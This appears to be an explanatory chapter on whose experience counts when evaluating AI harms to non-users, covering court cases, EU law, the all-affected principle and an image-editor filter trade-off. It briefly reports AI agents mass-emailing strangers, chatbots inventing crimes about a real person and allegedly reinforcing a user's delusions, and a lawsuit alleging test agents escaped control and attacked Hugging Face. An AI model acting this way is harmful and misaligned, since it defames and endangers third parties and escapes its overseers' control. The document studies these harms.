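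*Simulated recipients* are the best solution for studying what an AI does. A set of fake inboxes would have shown Sage that its agents interpreted kindness as mass email, and no programmer would have received anything. But simulations are a poor substitute for real people when evaluators want to know how people will react. A language model playing Pike might write a polite reply, and the evaluator couldn't tell from it that the real Pike would be furious.

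Testing on paid volunteers is a middle option. Before the Zurich experiment became public, OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were by having them answer posts taken from r/changemyview in a closed environment, with human testers rating the replies. The moderators cited this as proof that researchers could study persuasion without experimenting on the forum's members. This method avoids deceiving anyone, but a tester rating a reply may react differently from someone whose own opinion is being challenged. It would have been a sensible first step for the Zurich team, and the results could have shown whether it was still worth asking the moderators to allow a field experiment.

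Researchers can also *observe exposure that happens anyway*. People already receive emails from AI agents, as Schneier did, and argue with bots on Reddit. An evaluator can find these people and interview those who agree, without adding to the harm from the original exposure. After the AI Village emails, for example, researchers could have contacted everyone on the agents' mailing records to learn how many were angry, indifferent or pleased. The public complaints don't show this because they came from people annoyed enough to post.

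Without random assignment, though, the results may mislead. If bots post in the threads where people are easiest to persuade, a comparison with other threads will exaggerate the bots' influence. An observer may also discover harm that is still happening. Someone who finds a false tip in an agent's log should tell the police immediately, even if the warning ruins the study.

The people best placed to observe are often the people causing the exposure. An AI company that gives its agents access to email can release the feature, watch what recipients do, and call the work observation because it ran no experiment. That description is fair if the messages would have gone out without the study. An outside researcher who interviews the recipients can usually tell whether they would have, but a company that chose when to release the feature, and to whom, may not be able to.

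## Who has standing to take part in an evaluation

A company that studies the people its product affects usually decides for itself whose experience counts. Anyone who wants to challenge that decision needs *standing*, a recognised claim to be heard. In law, standing is the right to bring a case, but a person can also have standing in a collective decision or in the design of an evaluation.

Suppose a company that manages the landlord's building wants to evaluate the chatbot that writes its letters. The neighbour could have three grounds for taking part. If the neighbour missed out on a new lease because of the false line about two warnings, they have suffered an *injury* and can ask for a remedy. If the company's decision about the chatbot will affect everyone in the building, the neighbour has a *democratic claim* to a say in it. The neighbour also has *knowledge* the evaluator lacks, namely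 that the warnings never happened.

A person may have only some of these grounds for taking part. A resident never mentioned in a letter has suffered no injury but may still deserve a say. A retired housing officer may know a lot about false warnings without being affected by these warnings.

### Injury in American courts

To sue in a US federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court can probably remedy. The leading case on false information in a company's files is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, sold businesses a service that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. A salesman refused to sell a car to one of them, Sergio Ramirez,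 because of the alert, and Ramirez's wife had to buy it in her own name.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. Between January and July 2011, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Court held that those 1,853 could sue over the agency's careless procedures because their harm closely resembled defamation. TransUnion objected that its alerts were literally true because they mentioned only a "potential match". The Court answered that calling someone a potential terrorist does much the same kind of harm as calling them a terrorist. By that reasoning, a chatbot's statement about someone could still injure them even if it included the word "reportedly".

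The other 6,332 people also had misleading alerts in their files, but both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent none of their reports to potential creditors in those seven months. The Court held that they could not sue for damages over the alerts, which it compared to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The comparison would also fit a false line that stays in the landlord's drafts, but not one posted in the group chat.

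The Court demanded a kind of proof that an evaluator might not need. The plaintiffs had claimed damages for a period of 46 months, and argued that TransUnion had probably sent many more of the reports outside the seven months that the agreed count covered. If it sent reports at a steady rate and everyone was equally likely to need one, the share of people with at least one report sent would rise from 23% to

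1 − (6,332/8,185)^(46/7) ≈ 81%.

That would include about 4,800 of the 6,332. An evaluator could publish this estimate with a warning that it may be too high, since everyone in the case had asked for their file during those seven months and may have been applying for credit at the time. The Court called the plaintiffs' argument serious but rejected it. It thought the inference was too weak to establish any particular number, and noted that the lawyers could have tried to contact the people to find out.

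The 6,332 people might have done better if they had asked for an order to prevent future harm. A court can grant one if the danger is imminent and substantial, but the danger alone is not enough for damages. The Court also noted that there was no evidence these people knew about the alerts, and found it hard to see how an unknown risk could have injured them. People who appear in a sexualised fake they have never heard of have a more basic problem, because they don't know there is anything to sue over, even though others may have seen the image, which may make the injury concrete.

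Four of the nine justices dissented. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reports that Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for all four, thought even people whose reports stayed inside the company had suffered harm. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that lower courts have since applied the decision in contradictory ways. The decision binds only federal courts, and states can set more generous rules for their own courts.

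The majority's rule is defensible for deciding who gets money, but it would be a bad way to choose whom an evaluation counts, because a tester would want to find all 8,185 misleading alerts before any business asked for them.

### Complaints in Europe

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, would probably have struggled to get damages under the American rule. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy organisation filed on his behalf, Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

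Holmen had typed the question himself, so he was both the user and the person described. Noyb does not identify anyone who was misled by the text, and describes the harm as what might happen if it reached people in his community. Holmen told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire" (BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). An American court might treat the text like a letter that was never sent and find no injury, although the Supreme Court left open whether distress about a risk could itself be an injury.

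European data-protection law doesn't require anyone else to have read the text. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations to keep personal data accurate. Article 77 lets people complain to a regulator about the handling of their own data, and Article 80 lets a non-profit complain on their behalf. Noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, and to restrict the company's use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and suggested a fine.

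Filing such a complaint is easier than getting a result. Ireland's regulator had taken the lead by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, whether a hallucination counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A court can also overturn a regulator's decision. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, without deciding whether the company had committed the alleged violations (PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*).

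The EU's AI Act has three further provisions that could help people affected by AI. Two depend on whether a system is classed as *high-risk*, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Article | Who can use it | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
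| 27 | Nobody directly, as it is a duty on public bodies and some companies | An assessment, before a high-risk system is first used, of which groups it may affect and how it could harm them | 2 December 2027 |
| 85 | Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act | A complaint to the authority that supervises AI products | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | A person facing a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably of little use until the high-risk rules apply |

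Article 85 is the most open of the three, since people can complain without being affected themselves. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the person complaining to compensation or a ruling on their case. Article 27 requires an organisation to consider affected groups but not to consult them. The Act's preamble only suggests involving their representatives where appropriate.

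Article 86 would help a job applicant whom an employer rejected based on an AI ranking. It would not help an applicant whose own letter lost credibility because rivals used chatbots, since no AI system judged that applicant. It also would not help the landlord's neighbour, because an ordinary chatbot that writes letters is not a high-risk system.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

A user and a non-user can have separate claims arising from the same conversations. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of talking to ChatGPT. Both estates are suing OpenAI.

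Adams's estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed her son Soelberg's delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. The estate calls her an "innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" and says she could not protect herself from a danger she could not see (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and did not address the merits of the allegations. Soelberg's estate filed its own suit later in December, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to both his suicide and the killing.

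OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's case was already before a state court. The two estates make the same kinds of legal claim, such as defective design and failure to warn. Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that the two cases may raise different questions, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. One is whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death, and the other is whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. OpenAI might also have known about one risk and not the other. Seeborg did not decide whether the company was responsible for either death.

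An evaluator needs to make the same distinction. A chatbot that directs suicidal users to a helpline may protect them while doing nothing for a relative whom a user has come to see as an enemy. An on-screen warning could have reached Soelberg but not his mother, and a study that tracked only users' outcomes would have recorded his death and left out hers.

Non-users also have less access to evidence. Soelberg posted videos of some of his chats, but they show no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. Adams's estate says OpenAI declined to provide the full history. The estates may need those records to show what the chatbot contributed, and Adams was never able to see them.

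### Harms to the public at large

Individual lawsuits work badly when a harm is spread over many people, each of whom has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. One old legal answer is *public nuisance*, which California defines as a nuisance that affects "an entire community or neighborhood" or a considerable number of people, even if some suffer more than others (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person (Counsel Stack's *California § 3493*). Otherwise, an authorised public body or official has to act.

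If AI agents flooded a city's emergency line with false reports, a resident who merely felt less safe would have no private claim for public nuisance. Someone whose ambulance came late might have one, and the state's attorney general could sue on behalf of everyone.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought such a suit against OpenAI in November 2026. It concerns AI agents that escaped from the company's tests, rather than what ChatGPT tells its users. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants the court to order an end to the alleged nuisance and impose civil penalties. It argues that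 governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It wants OpenAI to bear this cost, which economists would call an externality.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be true, but it does not answer the complaint that outsiders bear the consequences of the tests. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also asked a court to end an alleged public nuisance, in a June 2026 suit over ChatGPT itself. If that claim succeeds, public nuisance law could become relevant to the everyday effects of chatbots.

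A public official can speak for people who don't know they were harmed, and can demand records that a private person would struggle to get. But California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An official can also decline to sue, and the neighbour can't force one to. Some harms may not count as nuisances. California's list covers things such as injury to health and obstruction of property (Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009)), and a general loss of trust in video would be hard to fit under either.

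### Should everyone affected have a say?

Damages come after an injury, whereas a democratic claim is a claim to share in a decision before anyone has been hurt, such as a developer's choice of which harms to test for.

The best-known basis for such a claim is the *all-affected principle*. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The argument for the principle goes roughly as follows:

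1. A vote settles a question democratically only if the right people can take part.
2. The group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on that.
3. Membership usually depends on territory or citizenship. This is reasonable to the extent that people who live together have interests that affect one another.
4. If shared territory matters only for that reason, it is a poor basis for excluding outsiders whose interests are also at stake.
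5. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should therefore have a say in it.

The second premise is hard to deny. The third and fourth are easier to dispute, because some people think a shared history or shared institutions matter in their own right. That objection is weaker for AI products, since a developer in San Francisco, a user in Leeds and a woman in Lagos whose photo the user alters may share no institutions.

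The step from being affected by a decision to having a say in it can also be challenged. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but none of them should get a vote on it. So being affected isn't enough to give someone a say when the decision belongs to somebody else by right. A developer might say the same about its own product. But the woman's choice takes nothing that belonged to the men, whereas a fake nude uses someone else's face. Nozick's example supports the landlord's freedom to write a dull letter better than it supports the freedom to write one with invented warnings.

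Another objection is that who is affected can depend on what the group decides. Suppose the maker of an image editor holds a vote on whether to pay for the removal of fakes from other websites. A "yes" would change the lives of the people in the fakes, but a "no" would leave things as they are, so on a narrow reading of "affected" those people should not have voted. The maker would therefore need to know the result before it could decide who was entitled to vote.

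The usual fix is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. The people shown in the fakes then qualify, since they lose possible help if the answer is no. But who qualifies also depends on which options are on the agenda, so a company could exclude people by never proposing anything that would help them. To prevent that, the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda could affect. Goodin concluded from this reasoning that virtually everyone in the world would have a say in virtually everything.

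The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it may give almost everyone a claim to take part. Many people regard that as a reason to reject the principle for national elections. It is less of a problem for an evaluation, because a random sample of the public can decide on everyone's behalf. People can also have a say without a vote, for example through a chance to object and a right to a reply.

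### Influence in proportion to stake

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Almost everyone may then have some claim to take part, but most people's claims are tiny.

Suppose a developer is considering a stricter filter for its image editor. Let *uᵢ* be how much better or worse off the filter would make person *i*. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote is weighted by |*uᵢ*|, the filter wins exactly when Σ*uᵢ* > 0. The same kind of total determined whether the landlord's letter did more good than harm.

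Suppose the filter inconveniences each of 500 users by 1 point and spares each of three women a loss of 200 points. It would lose by 500 to 3 if every vote counted equally, but win by 600 to 500 if votes were weighted by how much each person stood to gain or lose.

Weighting votes by stakes requires knowing the stakes beforehand, and finding them out is often the purpose of the evaluation. People also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes. And with 10,000 users instead of 500, the weighted vote would go against the three women by a wide margin. Whether that is the right result depends on whether many small annoyances can outweigh a few severe harms, which ethicists still dispute. An evaluator could avoid some of these problems with a rougher version of the idea, reserving a fixed share of panel seats for people at risk of serious harm without trying to measure each person's stake.

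A rival view, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say only to people subject to a rule or an authority. Nancy Fraser defended a version of it in *Scales of Justice* (2008), partly because the all-affected principle can't single anyone out if everything affects everything else. Under the all-subjected principle, members of the forum used in the University of Zurich's covert Reddit experiment would have had a say because the forum's rules applied to them, but someone who found a thread through a search engine would not, even if one of the invented stories misled them.

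Read strictly, this principle gives non-users no say in a company's evaluations, because a company does not govern them. They would have a say only as citizens, through laws about AI. But a developer's decision about how many abusive images to tolerate works much like a rule for the people in the photos, who can't opt out of it. Someone who accepts that comparison will want to count those people as subject to the decision. "Subject to" could then mean little more than "affected by", which would bring back the problem of including everyone.

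### What affected people know

Some people deserve a hearing, whatever their rights, because an evaluation would be worse without them. The sociologist Brian Wynne described one such case in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted sales of sheep. Officials expected the problem to pass within weeks because scientists had relied on knowledge of clay soils, but the local soil was peaty and the restrictions lasted for years. In one experiment, researchers fenced sheep into treated plots. Farmers objected that hill sheep do badly when penned, and the researchers later abandoned the experiment.

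Similar mistakes are possible in studies of AI. The ten-country survey of image-based abuse, for example, left "no impact" off its list of answers about harm. If the researchers had first tested the questions on a few people who had been through such abuse, those people might have noticed the omission.

Affected people's experience has limits as evidence. The person in a fake image knows how it affected them, but not how common such images are. A job applicant may wrongly blame a rejection on other applicants' use of chatbots. Evaluators should therefore rely heavily on affected people when deciding what to measure, and less when estimating rates or causes.

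Standard guidance tends to leave evaluators to find affected non-users themselves. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill studied 27 toolkits for AI ethics, such as checklists and worksheets for product teams. They found that toolkits often tell teams to consider or involve outside stakeholders but offer little support for doing so, especially where some people have much less power than others. A team that has to complete a form and has no budget will probably imagine what a non-user would say. It would do better to trace real outputs to the people they affect, or to ask organisations that already hear from those people.

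A more serious worry is that participation changes nothing except the company's reputation. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens, and classed consultation as tokenism when nothing guarantees that officials will act on it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI, which they call "participation-washing". A company might hold three workshops where victims of deepfakes relive a painful experience, then ignore what they said and mention the workshops in its launch announcement to help sell the product.

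Defenders can reply that even a weak consultation sometimes catches a mistake, and that without one the company decides alone. Both sides have a point, and outsiders could check which is closer to the truth in a given case if the company published participants' requests before the evaluation began, then later listed which it followed and why it refused the others. If participants proposed 12 outcomes and the company measured none of them, readers would have reason to doubt that the consultation influenced the evaluation. Participants should also be paid and be free to publish their disagreement.

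### A worked case: evaluating an image editor

Suppose a developer is evaluating an app that edits photos on request. Users restore old family pictures and remove strangers from holiday photos, but some try to make fake nude images of people they know. Four groups could take part in the evaluation.

| Group | What they can contribute | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims | How the abuse unfolds, and which effects last | Victims who told nobody or don't know about the image |
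| Random sample of the public | A judgment by people with no special tie to the product | Details that take time to learn, and the experience of victims |
| Advocacy groups | Patterns across many cases, and legal and technical experience | Harms that no group campaigns about |
| Users | Legitimate uses and needless refusals | Effects on the people in their photos |

*Choosing outcomes* depends mostly on knowledge, so victims, advocacy groups and users should all propose them. A developer working alone might count only how many explicit images the app produces. A victim might also want to know how many people saw an image and whether it came back after removal. An advocacy group could add threats from people who made an image but never posted it. Users would point out that refusals can block legitimate requests, such as a woman's request to retouch a surgical scar in her own photo. The evaluators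 can advise on what is measurable, but if they drop an outcome because it can't be measured, they should say so publicly.

Setting thresholds is a different kind of task. Say the app gets 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are abusive. A strict filter stops 99% of the abusive requests but refuses 2% of the legitimate ones, while a looser filter stops 95% and refuses 0.2%.

| Filter | Abusive images made per day | Legitimate edits refused per day |
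|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 199,800 |
| Loose | 500 | 19,980 |

The strict filter prevents 400 more abusive images but causes about 180,000 more refusals, or 450 for each image prevented. No measurement can settle whether that is a good trade. Neither users nor victims should decide alone, because users gain from the looser filter while other people bear most of the harm, and victims have every reason to want the strictest filter, however it affects others. A random sample of the public, after hearing from both groups, has the best claim to decide. Some limits, such as the ban on sexual images of children, should not be put to a vote at all.

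The sample also has to be large enough, or the victims' evidence good enough, for its members to understand the harm. If 8% of adults have had someone alter an image of them sexually, as that ten-country survey suggests, a randomly drawn jury of 12 would have a 37% chance of including none of them (0.92¹²). Victims should therefore appear as witnesses, so that the jury hears about their experience even if none of its members share it.

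Anyone should be able to see the overall figures, because almost anyone's photo could end up in the app. Advocacy groups and independent researchers need enough detail to check the developer's counts, but hardly anyone needs to see the images. The developer also has a good reason to withhold the exact wording of requests that got past the filter.

The right to *demand a remedy* belongs above all to the people in the images, because they are the ones injured. They should be able to get an image deleted and learn who had access to it. An organisation could act for them with their permission, as noyb does for Holmen. Users need only a way to appeal a refusal. Members of the random sample have no claim to a remedy unless they are victims themselves.

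That leaves people who don't know that an image of them exists. If the evaluators find such a person in the app's records, telling them may cause distress, but if nobody tells them, they can't demand anything. The developer is badly placed to decide, since any victim it informs could sue. A regulator or an independent helpline could contact them instead and let them decide how much they want to know.
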